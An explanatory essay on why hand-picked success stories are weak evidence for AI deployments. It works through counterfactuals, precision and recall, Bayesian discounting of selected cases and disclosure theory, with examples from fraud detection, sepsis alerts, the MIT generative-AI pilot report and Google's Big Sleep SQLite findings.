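# Success Stories and Counterfactual Evidence in Judging AI Deployments

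## What a success story shows and what it leaves out

Companies and governments that deploy AI systems often defend the decision with success stories. A security firm describes an attack that its model stopped, or a hospital describes a patient whose infection an alert caught in time. A success story is a single case, chosen by someone, in which an AI system did good by that person's account. Evaluators usually also want evidence about the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people or systems without the tool. A tool may have a long record of real and impressive catches and still change very little.

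This happens partly because of what developers measure. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, surveyed prediction tools in courts, hospitals, schools and welfare offices. They argue that developers mostly test these tools on how well they predict, and that no mechanism holds anyone accountable for whether people end up better off. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, similarly argue that academic researchers often treat deployment as the endpoint.

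### An invented fraud detector

Suppose a state agency pays unemployment and disability benefits through twenty regional offices. It buys an AI fraud detector and turns it on in ten of them. A year later, it publishes five cases of fraud that the detector caught. In one, a man applied for disability benefits while running a roofing company. In another, someone was collecting payments for a woman who had died three years earlier. The other three are just as vivid, and the agency estimates that it saved about $30,000 per case.

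Anyone persuaded by this has accepted that the events happened as told, that the money would have gone out if the detector had been off, that these five cases resemble the rest of the detector's work, and that the savings outweighed the false alarms, staff attention and missed fraud. The agency has offered evidence for the first of these but little for the others.

Even the first is less certain than it looks, because deciding that a case is fraud takes judgement. The roofer may have declared his income on a form that the agency lost. Michigan's unemployment agency made wrong findings of fraud on a large scale through an automated system that it ran from October 2013 to August 2015. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, from the agency's parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency (2017), reports that staff reviewed 62,784 penalties that people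 had not appealed, and reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone. In most of the reversed cases the claimant had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. So an official looking for five good stories in 2014 could have found five real overpayments in which nobody had committed fraud.

Totals can be as misleading as anecdotes. *State review* (2016), from the radio station Michigan Public, reported that penalties and interest in the agency's contingent fund had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Before the review, that growth could have looked like successful enforcement. By August 2017, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

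### The outcome nobody sees

Now grant that the roofer was a fraud. How much did the detector save? Statisticians answer with a pair of quantities called potential outcomes. Let Y be the money the agency wrongly pays on a claim over the year. Then Y(1) is that sum if the detector is on, Y(0) is the sum if it is off, and the effect of the detector on that claim is

Y(1) − Y(0).

The detector flagged the roofer before any payment went out, so Y(1) is zero. The agency assumes Y(0) is $30,000, which makes the effect −$30,000, a saving. But nobody observed Y(0), because the detector was on. No one can observe both outcomes for the same unit, so no one can observe the effect itself. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference." *Causal Inference: A Tale of Three Frameworks* (2025) describes it as a missing data problem, since every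 unit lacks at least one of its two values. In a success story, the teller fills in the missing value, usually with the worst that could have happened.

Holland also pointed out that an effect is always relative to some alternative. With the detector off, the agency still has auditors, and let's say it compares its claims with tax records every spring. If that comparison would have exposed the roofer after $5,000 had gone out, then Y(0) is $5,000 and the detector saved a sixth of what the agency announced. Liu and colleagues call this alternative the "bureaucratic counterfactual", a term from Johnson and Zhang's work on how organisations decide without a predictive model, typically with manual rules and categories of eligibility. The agency may also have alternatives it never tried. Coyne (2026), in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, a policy brief for public bodies, suggests asking whether simpler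 process improvements would reach the same goal. Compared with a second tax check each autumn, the detector might have saved nothing on the roofer.

Hospitals have had the same problem with sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which early treatment matters. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert system from a medical-records company, had a headline accuracy figure of 87%. Mirugwe (2026) notes in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* that the figure fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model had largely learned to detect that a doctor was already worried. Each alert on a septic patient could be reported as a success, but many gave staff no new information.

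The second version does better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that in the cases the model caught, its alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours (depending on the health system) before the first sign that clinicians had recognised the condition. This is evidence of a marginal contribution, meaning what a tool adds to the people and tools already in place. It does not show an effect on patients, and the study was not designed to measure deaths.

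Is there any way round the missing value? For a single case Holland allows one, which is to assume that the unit would have behaved as it did before, or as similar units do. When someone flicks a switch and the light comes on, nobody asks for a control group (unless the light had been flickering on its own beforehand). Benefit claims are rarely so well behaved, and for them the usual move is to give up on the individual effect and estimate an average. The average most relevant to a deployment is the effect on the treated, meaning on those who actually got the tool:

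ATT = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

Here E is the average, and T = 1 marks the claims that the detector screened. *Fairness through Equality of Effort* (2019) describes the quantity as how the average outcome would change if everyone who received one treatment had received the other instead.

The condition T = 1 covers every claim in the ten offices with the detector, including honest claims and frauds the detector missed, because the agency exposed all of them to the tool. The five published claims are a tiny and unusual part of that group. With an average, Y(0) also no longer has to come from the same claims. The ten offices without the detector can supply it if they resemble the ten that have it, and most of the work in evaluation goes into establishing that resemblance.

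### The denominator

Next, how typical are the five? That depends on the denominator, the total number of cases from which the successes came. Suppose the ten offices handled 100,000 claims in the year, and that an all-knowing auditor could sort them like this:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 98,950 | 99,750 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

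Precision is the share of a tool's alarms that are correct, here 200 of 250, or 80%. Recall is the share of real cases the tool catches, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. So this detector's alarms are usually correct, but it misses four out of five frauds.

The agency could also turn up the sensitivity. If the detector then flags 4,000 claims, 800 of them fraudulent, recall rises to 80%, precision drops to 20%, and 3,200 honest people receive a letter about suspected fraud. Both versions catch the roofer and the dead woman's impostor. The agency could publish the same five stories about either, so a reader who has only the stories can't tell which version the agency uses.

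All five come from the top left cell of the table. The agency knows the rest of the top row if it investigates its alarms properly. But it has little reason to recheck unflagged claims, so it would have to check a random sample of them to estimate the number of missed frauds, which is 800 here. How far to discount the five depends on how the agency picked them.

Real sepsis alerts perform more like the sensitive detector than the cautious one. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. They set each system's alarm threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, and between 13% and 26% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis. The 13% comes from the University of Michigan, where about 41 in every 1,000 encounters in the analysis had sepsis. The model caught about 25 of them and raised false alarms on 17% of the other 959, or 163 encounters,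 so 25 of its 188 alarms were correct. Because most patients don't have sepsis, even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones, and fraud detectors have the same problem.

Precision also depends on what counts as one alarm. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined the same version of the Epic model at another threshold. Precision was 14.5% when counted by hospital stay, but about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one, when counted by individual prediction, which is closer to what a nurse sees on the screen. Both numbers are correct, and a vendor free to choose will presumably prefer the higher one.

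High precision doesn't guarantee an effect either. If the auditors and the tax check would have stopped all 200 of the cautious detector's real frauds before any money went out, Y(1) equals Y(0) on every claim, even though precision is still 80% and the agency still has 200 true catches to choose from. A tool can also fail because nobody acts on what it reports. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended job programmes for unemployed people, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. Mirugwe reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the first Epic model's alerts in 2023.

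### Can it, does it often, is anyone better off

Success stories tend to conflate claims about capability (the system can do this), frequency (it does this often) and net value (using it leaves the world better off than the alternative would). Medicine makes similar distinctions. Haynes (1999), in *Can it work?*, credits the British epidemiologist Archie Cochrane with separating efficacy (does a treatment do more good than harm under ideal circumstances?), effectiveness (does it do so in ordinary practice?) and efficiency (is it worth the resources it consumes?). The match isn't exact, since Cochrane's first two questions weigh good against harm, whereas a capability claim about an AI system often leaves harm out.

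Claims about capability, frequency and net value need different evidence. One well-documented case can establish capability, which may be very valuable if people had doubted it. The roofer's case shows that the detector can find a fraud of that type. Establishing frequency requires the whole table. Calculating net value requires Y(0) and the costs, and the invented agency can do it if it is willing to guess.

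Suppose the 200 frauds were worth $600,000, or $3,000 each on average, a tenth of the average in the published stories. Suppose also that the auditors would have stopped 150 of them in time. The detector then accounts for only the other 50, worth $150,000 at the average value. Spread over 100,000 screened claims, the effect on the treated is −$1.50 per claim. Staff spent $50,000 checking the 250 alarms, at $200 each, and the licence cost $120,000. The agency can truthfully announce that its detector caught $600,000 of fraud, but buying it left the agency $20,000 worse off. That loss doesn't include the harm to the 50 honest claimants whose payments were wrongly stopped.

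The guess could be wrong in the other direction. Perhaps the auditors used the time they saved to find other frauds, or word spread and fewer people attempted fraud. Those gains would also belong in the average, but a list of catches would not include them.

Real deployments have produced both kinds of result. Wisconsin schools use an early warning system that flags pupils at risk of dropping out. An observational study that Liu and colleagues cite suggested that the system had weak or no effects on how the pupils fared. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The Georgia programme combined data with advice, which may partly explain the difference, but two cases aren't enough to tell.

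Even a large improvement after a tool is introduced may have other causes. In 2017 New Jersey introduced an algorithmic risk assessment to inform judges' decisions about pretrial detention, and detention afterwards fell by 67%. Liu and colleagues, who report that figure, warn that the success stories of such tools are hard to separate from the wider movement for prosecutorial reform. A good pilot isn't enough to establish a tool's impact either. Wilder and Zhou recommend that researchers use pilots to learn whether a system is feasible to run and what goes wrong, and leave claims about its impact to studies designed to measure it.

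A story of AI failure needs the same scrutiny. One claimant whom a computer wrongly labels a fraud shows that such errors can happen. Michigan's review is much stronger evidence because it reports errors as a share of the cases reviewed, but it still lacks a counterfactual. Another 22,589 of the reviewed cases started with the computer and then went to a human investigator, and reviewers reversed 44% of those findings. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but the figure suggests that people were making many of the same mistakes. Measuring how much harm the automation itself did would require the error rate of staff who worked without the computer from the start.

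## How much to discount a story chosen by its teller

The invented agency picked its five fraud cases from a year's work, and we can use probability theory to calculate how much that selection matters. A chosen story can provide nearly as much evidence as a random one, or almost none, depending mostly on how many cases the teller had to choose from and how many the teller shows.

### The likelihood ratio of a chosen case

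Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. If H is the claim that a tool is useful and E is the evidence, then

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The left side is the odds on H after seeing the evidence, and the first bracket is the odds before. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a reader gives the tool a one in five chance of being useful, or odds of 1 to 4. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds to 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the probability at 20%.

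E is hard to define. The reader has learned that the agency looked over its year and chose to show the roofer's case, which is slightly different from learning that the detector caught the roofer. The probability of E therefore depends on the agency's habits as well as on the detector.

One of the ten offices with the detector handles 10,000 claims a year, about 1% of them fraudulent. A worthless detector that flags one claim in ten at random will still catch a real fraud in about 0.1% of claims. A useful detector, if we generously assume it flags every fraud, will catch one in about 1% of claims. We will call each fraud flagged by either detector a striking catch.

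If an outside auditor draws one claim at random and it turns out to be a striking catch, the likelihood ratio is 1% divided by 0.1%, which is 10. Now let the agency search all its claims and publish one catch. It can do this whenever it has at least one, and if each of n claims has probability p of being a catch, the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 10,000 claims, this probability is 99.995% for the worthless detector, which flags people at random, and practically 100% for the useful one, which never misses a fraud. The likelihood ratio is 1.00005, so a reader who started at 20% should stay there after hearing the story.

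The discount is much milder when the pool is small:

| Claims the teller can choose from | Chance the worthless tool has a catch to show | Chance the useful tool has one | Likelihood ratio of one chosen catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | practically 100% | 1.00005 |

A village doctor who reports one good result after trying a tool on a hundred patients has therefore told her listeners quite a lot, while a company that reports one from the millions of events it processes each day has told them almost nothing about its tool's hit rate. Collections of stories are even weaker evidence, because they are drawn from all the cases that every possible teller handled. If a hundred vendors each process 10,000 cases with worthless tools, and one case in a thousand produces a catch by coincidence, they will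 have about a thousand such catches between them.

Publishing five stories instead of one barely helps. The worthless detector produces about ten catches a year on average and at least five in 97% of years, so the ratio is about 1.03. The ratio rises to 1.8 for ten stories, 12 for fifteen and about 290 for twenty. Fifty stories are overwhelming evidence, since the worthless detector would make that many catches less than once in a billion billion years.

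That last number is somewhat suspect because it depends entirely on the 0.1%. If the worthless detector flags half of all claims instead of a tenth, it will catch about fifty frauds a year by luck, and fifty published stories will have a ratio of only about 2. A reader needs to know how often such a catch would happen by coincidence, which depends on the number of alarms, and the stories don't include that number. One case can be strong enough evidence on its own when coincidence is practically impossible.

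### The teller's rule

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, a well-known informal account of this problem, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer says only true things but does not say everything he knows. If there are enough signs of what the box contains, he can choose which to mention and make a listener who takes each one at face value believe anything.

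A simpler example in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* uses a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips were heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads? Yudkowsky's answer is that it could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention, and the arithmetic bears him out:

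- If the speaker had settled on those three flips in advance and would have reported them either way, each head doubles the odds, and the report favours a heads-biased coin by 8 to 1.
- If the speaker was listing every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the same sentence counts 16 to 1 against.
- If the speaker wanted to promote heads and would have named three whenever there were three to name, the report favours heads by only about 1.4 to 1.

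Success stories have the same ambiguity. The calculation that gave five stories a ratio of 1.03 assumed that the office wanted five stories and had at least five to choose from. If the five were all the tool's catches that year, they would be strong evidence against the tool, because a useful tool would have made about a hundred.

In the discussion under the essay, Yudkowsky said that a listener's belief should rise as the arguer adds points, then drop suddenly when he finishes, because the listener then knows that he had no more. Another commenter suggested comparing the arguer's evidence with what someone equally skilled would have found if the truth were evenly balanced. Evidence that matches this benchmark should leave the listener's estimate where it started, and weaker evidence should lower it. For the office in the example, a natural benchmark is the ten catches expected from luck.

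### What silence means

The office published five stories when it could have published its alarm count and its precision. Economists interpret such choices with the theory of verifiable disclosure, which covers sellers who can stay silent or be vague but cannot lie.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller who knows how many apples, from 0 to 100, are in a box. He may say anything true about the number, such as "there are at least six apples". A sensible buyer will conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer will conclude that the box is empty. A seller who expects this does best to state the true number, even if no law requires it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman with several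 pieces of data about a product. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, he will suppose that it is very unfavourable, so the salesman will disclose everything.

Economists call this process unravelling. Smith's Stanford slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, employers will assume that the rest average 2.9. Everyone above 2.9 then has a reason to reveal their grades too, which lowers the average of those still silent to 2.45. This continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain by disclosing.

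In practice many people stay silent without suffering that penalty. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers hold back information whose release would not harm the business. One of his explanations is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, so they value the company somewhere between what it would be worth in each case.

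Even if only one student in ten has lost their transcript and can't prove it, Dye's condition implies that students with averages below about 2.48, roughly the bottom quarter of the class, now gain by keeping quiet, because employers will credit them with 2.48. If half the students have lost their transcripts, the cut-off rises to about 2.83.

### An operator with complete logs

Dye's excuse probably doesn't apply to an AI operator like the agency. The agency's software records every alarm, and its staff presumably record what each investigation found, so the agency knows how many claims it flagged and what share of the flags were right. Readers know it has these figures. Smith argues more generally that when managers plainly have the information, ignorance can't explain their silence, and the likelier reason is some cost of disclosing it.

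The agency could well have reasons to withhold some information. Detailed figures might show fraudsters what the detector misses, and case files contain private information. But publishing the total number of alarms and the share that were right would do little to help fraudsters or expose private information.

Drawbacks to disclosure also justify silence only in the lower part of the range. In the grades example, suppose that revealing a transcript hurts a student as much as losing a quarter of a grade point. Students below 2.5 will then stay silent, and the rest will reveal their grades. So a reader who accepts that disclosure has drawbacks should still infer that the hidden number is on the low side, but not that it is the worst possible.

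The five stories can't show whether the detector is the cautious one or the sensitive one. The missing precision figure is some evidence for the sensitive one, because an agency that could report that four in five of its alarms were right would have an obvious reason to do so. The strength of that evidence depends on whether anyone asked for the figure and how often agencies with good figures forget to publish them, so it is only a reason to lean towards the sensitive version.

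Dye's excuse for silence, that a manager may have no information to disclose, is much more plausible for the number of missed frauds, since the agency may never have checked its unflagged claims. But Dye's managers lack information by chance, whereas an agency can choose not to look. If readers excuse every operator who has no data on missed cases, operators have less reason to collect any.

Milgrom also considered a case closer to success stories, in which the buyer can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. The salesman reports the k best, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the weakest one he has seen. This works when the buyer knows N. Most readers of success stories face an uncertain N that nobody can verify, a case Milgrom mentioned but did not explore.

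### When selection helps the reader

Selection can also make evidence more informative. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a larger batch with the same number of results chosen at random. Depending on the distribution of the noise in the data, the highest results can be always better or always worse for the person deciding.

Suppose each test of a tool gives its true quality plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 results is too high by about 2.5 on average, with a standard deviation of only about 0.43. A reader who knows that it is the best of 100 can therefore subtract 2.5 and get a better estimate than a random result would give.

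Whether selection helps the reader depends on the kind of noise, as well as on knowing the size of the batch. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), in an earlier version of the paper, show that selection helps with normal noise but hurts with exponential noise, which produces large positive flukes more often. Roughly, for selection to help, very high flukes have to be rare and very low ones common enough. They also find that uncertainty about the size of the batch tends to hurt the reader, although a selected sample of uncertain origin can still be more useful to the reader than a random one.

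Success stories rarely meet these conditions. A fraud detector's result on one claim is close to a yes or no, and the best of 10,000 such results is a yes however good or bad the detector is, so there is no score to discount. A story with a scale might do better, such as the hardest problem a system solved in a stated number of attempts. Sums of money also have a scale, but a few enormous frauds usually dominate them, so the largest catch of the year probably depends more on luck than on the detector.

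Some selection may also be worth tolerating because a researcher who gains from choosing the best results has more reason to run many tests. Di Tillio and colleagues show that, with some kinds of noise, the reader can end up better off, but the reader still has to know roughly how many tests were run.

### Do readers already make the discount?

An agency might reply that everybody knows press releases are selective, so nobody is misled. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports a relevant experiment, in which participants played a game based on Milgrom's model. A sender sees N noisy clues about a hidden value and can show up to K of them to a receiver. The sender gains when the receiver's guess is high, and the receiver gains when it is accurate. K was 1 or 3, N was K, 10 or 50, and both players knew the numbers.

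Senders mostly behaved as the theory predicts and showed better clues when they had more to choose from. Receivers became more sceptical as N grew, so the agency is partly right, but their guesses were still too high in every version of the game. Receivers were about equally bad at allowing for selected clues and for missing ones. Selection caused more error overall because it was far more common.

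The receivers in this experiment knew exactly how large the pool was, whereas a newspaper reader who sees five fraud cases doesn't know and would have to think to ask. People probably discount less in ordinary life than in this experiment, although a reader who already distrusts the agency might discount more. An experiment on a game adapted from *Persuasion Bias in Science*, by Di Tillio and colleagues, also found that people choosing the evidence followed the theory more closely than people judging it, and that the choosers always gained from being able to choose.

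Farina and colleagues also studied rules that force senders to fill all K slots. Such rules do little when N is large, since senders already fill the slots with their best clues. By the same reasoning, a law requiring agencies to publish at least five examples would have little effect on an office with a hundred to choose from.

The opposite worry is that readers who learn about selection will ignore everything the agency publishes. In the theory, the link between the truth and the receiver's guess does shrink to nothing as N grows with K fixed. But in the experiment, selected clues carried more information than predicted, because a minority of senders, whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse," would not show flattering clues when the hidden value was low. Some real officials are surely like that too, and a reader who discounts everything loses the information they provide.

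Yudkowsky warns against the same mistake. Someone who dislikes a claim can always say that its evidence was filtered, and the objection works equally well against every claim. He adds that a person who already knows a dispute well has less reason for suspicion, because the other side's arguments no longer suggest that there is unseen evidence for his own. In the full calculation for the agency, the discount can also be partial. It is small when there were only a hundred possible cases to choose from, and twenty stories from 10,000 claims are good evidence if a worthless tool really succeeds by chance 0.1% of the time. An operator can reduce the discount further by fixing which cases it will report before it knows how they turn out, and it can use a cryptographic commitment to prove that it did so.

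### Failure stories and the 95% figure

The same arithmetic applies to stories of harm. Suppose a sound system makes a dreadful mistake in 0.1% of cases and a dangerous one does so in 1%. A critic who can search 10,000 cases will find a dreadful mistake in either system, so a single published example has a likelihood ratio of about 1. But a critic who doesn't give the total number of cases has hardly weakened their case, because critics usually have no access to the logs and can't know it. Yudkowsky notes that courts rely on two opposed sides to bring out all the evidence between them. That works poorly here if only the operator holds the records.

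Statistics about failure can also be misleading. A well-known recent example concerns companies' trials of generative AI. Estrada (2025), in the *Fortune* article *MIT report*, reported that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIT's NANDA project. *The GenAI Divide* estimated that 60% of organisations had investigated an AI tool built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had successfully put one into use.

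So 5% is a share of all organisations, 80% of which had never run a pilot. Of those that had, 5 in 20 succeeded, so the failure rate was 75%. *Fortune* mixed up the denominators, and so did Challapally and colleagues, who write of a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions" and say elsewhere that 95% of organisations are getting zero return.

Even 75% may be too high. A tool counted as a success only if users or executives said it had caused a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. A pilot still in progress would not qualify, and large firms took nine months or longer to get from pilot to full use, while the research lasted six months. The same chart could have supported an optimistic headline, because the equivalent numbers for general chatbots such as ChatGPT were 80%, 50% and 40%, so about four in five organisations that piloted one went on to use it. The two sets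 of numbers are not directly comparable, though, because the strict definition of success was for task-specific tools.

Wiblin (2026), the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, made several of these criticisms. He also pointed out that the people behind the report were working on AI agents, the kind of product it recommends as the remedy. People who tell success stories have the same kind of interest, and readers should treat both alike. Such an interest is a reason to ask which other numbers were available, though it doesn't make the reported ones wrong.

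But Wiblin goes too far in the other direction. He calls a 25% success rate "very impressive" without giving a rate for ordinary software pilots. He also says that a quarter of the projects easily turned a profit, but the definition of success included productivity gains that someone had merely remarked on. The sample is too small to support his claims. As he notes, the percentages appear to come from interviews at 52 organisations, which would mean about ten pilots and two or three successes. With three successes in ten, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

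## When a single case is strong evidence

A hand-picked success story is usually weak evidence because even a worthless tool would probably produce one by luck in thousands of cases. If luck can't explain the success, it matters much less how many cases it was picked from.

### Proving that something is possible

One true instance is enough to show that a tool can do something. If the tool can't do it, an agency won't find a true instance even if it searches 10,000 cases. So selection does not weaken the evidence for this kind of claim, although it made the fraud stories unreliable evidence of the detector's hit rate.

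A single success shows ability only if it would be hard to achieve by accident, though. The worthless detector that flags a tenth of all claims at random also catches real frauds, because a yes-or-no alarm is easy to get right by accident. It is much harder to stumble on an input that crashes a heavily tested program, so one such result does show ability, provided that it is genuine and that the tool did the work.

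Doctors can reason the same way about harm. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, list four kinds of drug reaction that a single well-documented report can prove. One is a deposit in the body made of the drug itself, such as a kidney stone consisting mostly of triamterene, a drug that increases urine output. Nobody gets that stone without taking the drug, though a stone containing only a little triamterene may have already been forming when the drug joined it. They say that even when one report proves the reaction, measuring the risk requires separate data.

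### Effects too large for chance or bias

One case can also show that a treatment works, if the change is big and fast enough. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, describe a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. At a nurse's suggestion, the mother closed the clear nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came loose. If it had been stuck for two hours, that is 720 periods of ten seconds without movement, followed by one period in which the treatment worked. The rate ratio, which is the rate of success with the treatment divided by the rate without it, is

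1 ÷ (0.5 / 720) = 1,440

The bead never moved on its own, so the calculation uses 0.5 in place of zero to avoid dividing by zero. The probability of the bead coming out by chance in exactly that period is 1 in 720, or about 0.14%.

Selection still matters a little. If 720 clinics tried a useless trick under these conditions, there would be a 63% chance that at least one saw a bead drop out at the expected moment and could publish it as a success. Glasziou and colleagues acknowledge that doctors tend to report successes, so they looked for a series of cases and found one in which the method had worked for 15 of 19 children. They considered this enough to recommend the method without a randomised trial.

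Their rule of thumb requires the probability that chance alone explains the difference to be below 0.01 and the rate ratio to be above 10. They chose 10 because simulations suggest that hidden differences between treated and untreated patients would have to be implausibly strong to produce ratios beyond about 5 to 10. Hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, where non-randomised evidence badly misled doctors, had ratios of only about 2. They admit that the threshold is a matter of judgement and ask for more empirical work on it.

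The rule works best when we know what would have happened otherwise. Glasziou and colleagues rank medical conditions by how predictable they are without treatment. A lodged bead is stable, asthma comes in episodes, and a stroke is only a possible future event. A software flaw is like the bead, since it stays until someone changes the code. Sepsis is less predictable because it can change by the hour. A cyberattack that has not happened yet is like the stroke, so a story about preventing one is in the class that is hardest to judge.

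Even when an effect is dramatic, we may not know how much the intervention adds over the alternatives. One operation for severe heartburn cut the share of patients with abnormal test results from 95% to 5%. The operation obviously works, but Glasziou and colleagues say that only randomised trials can show whether it works better than drugs.

That second question is easier to answer in software than in medicine, because two tools can search identical copies of the same program, while a patient can't be copied. Holland showed that we can't observe both outcomes, with and without an intervention, for a single unit, but here we can nearly observe the outcome without the AI tool by running another tool on a copy. This comparison shows only whether the other tool finds the flaw, not whether anyone would have been harmed.

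### Four tests for the inside of a case

Political scientists often have just one war or one election to explain. Many of them use process tracing, which means examining the steps inside a case for clues that separate one explanation from another. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts such clues into four tests, according to whether passing is necessary or sufficient for accepting a claim. In a 2019 addendum he recommends later work that treats both as matters of degree, and this lets us write the tests as likelihood ratios. The percentages here are invented:

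| Test | Chance of the clue if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio if the clue turns up | Likelihood ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 99% | 50% | 2 | 0.02 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 0.2% | 100 | 0.8 |
| Doubly decisive | 99% | 1% | 99 | 0.01 |

Suppose a hospital says that its sepsis alert got a woman treated in time. The ward gave antibiotics faster than usual that night. This fits the claim, but it is only weak evidence, a "straw in the wind", because wards have quick nights for many reasons.

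The alert must also have fired before the doctor ordered the antibiotics. This is a hoop test, so the claim is false if the order came first. An earlier alert doesn't prove the claim, because the doctor may have been about to order them anyway.

If the nurse wrote at the time that the patient looked well and that she called the doctor only because of the alert, her note would be smoking-gun evidence that the alert prompted the call. Nurses rarely write such notes, so a missing one would be only weak evidence against this.

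A single piece of evidence can rarely settle whether a claim is true or false, but in software it sometimes can. If someone reports that a certain query crashes a database program, anyone can run the query and see whether it does.

Collier points out that several weaker tests can add up to a doubly decisive one. In his example, the story "Silver Blaze", Sherlock Holmes concludes that a racehorse killed its trainer. The evidence against the horse is mostly straws in the wind, but hoop tests rule out the other two suspects. This method fails if the list of suspects is incomplete. It is also harder to apply when explanations overlap, as they would if the alert and a worried relative both prompted the doctor to act sooner.

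Smoking-gun evidence needs some care when the person presenting it has many cases to search. Suppose the alert makes a difference to 1% of the 10,000 patients it flags. By the percentages in the table, 20 of those 100 patients will have a nurse's note like the one above, and so will about 20 of the other 9,900, which means about half of the hospital's most convincing stories would wrongly credit the alert.

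### Big Sleep's first SQLite flaw

Big Sleep is an AI agent that searches software for security flaws. Google Project Zero (2024), Google's vulnerability research team, built it with Google DeepMind and announced in November 2024 that it had found its first real-world flaw, in the widely used database engine SQLite.

The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones, and asked the agent to look for related problems the developers had not fixed. In the successful run, the agent's first test failed because it relied on a missing component. The agent found a substitute and eventually wrote a one-line query that crashed the program. SQLite uses −1 to mark a condition on a row's identifier, and one function treated the −1 as an ordinary column number and wrote data outside the memory reserved for it. The developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before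 it appeared in an official release.

The claim that the flaw was real passes a doubly decisive test, since anyone with that version of the code could run the query to check. The excerpts Google published from the agent's work are close to smoking-gun evidence that the agent found the flaw, although people had chosen the target and prepared the material.

The team then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, feeding the program large numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes, and found nothing in 150 CPU-hours. Most success stories lack such a comparison, but this one shows only a limited amount. If fuzzing finds a flaw like this at a steady rate, finding nothing in 150 CPU-hours rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one find per 50 CPU-hours. A machine with 32 processor cores gets through 150 CPU-hours in less than five hours. The announcement doesn't give the agent's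 running time or the number of code changes on which the agent found nothing, so readers can't calculate a rate ratio to compare with the threshold of 10.

Google Project Zero also reported that earlier fuzzing had missed the flaw partly because the usual set-ups either left out the relevant extension or contained an older version of the function. The team's fuzzer was poorly suited to database queries, and the team thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably do at least as well as the agent. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that Big Sleep finds what other methods can't.

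The failed fuzzing is better evidence that the agent didn't succeed by pure luck, because a great many altered inputs had not triggered the crash. Some luck may still have played a part, because the agent was vague about the problem it was looking for and found a slightly different one.

### The attack that Google says it foiled

In July 2025, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote in *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) that Big Sleep had used leads from the company's threat intelligence group to discover a critical SQLite flaw (CVE-2025-6965) that only attackers knew about. Google had predicted that attackers were about to use the flaw and "cut it off beforehand". Walker believed this was the first time an AI agent had been used to "directly foil efforts to exploit a vulnerability in the wild".

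A spokesperson gave more detail in The Record's *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. Google's analysts had found traces of attackers preparing to use an unknown flaw but could not identify it. They passed the clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. Google would not identify the attackers or describe the clues. It also refused to give SecurityWeek technical details for *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*.

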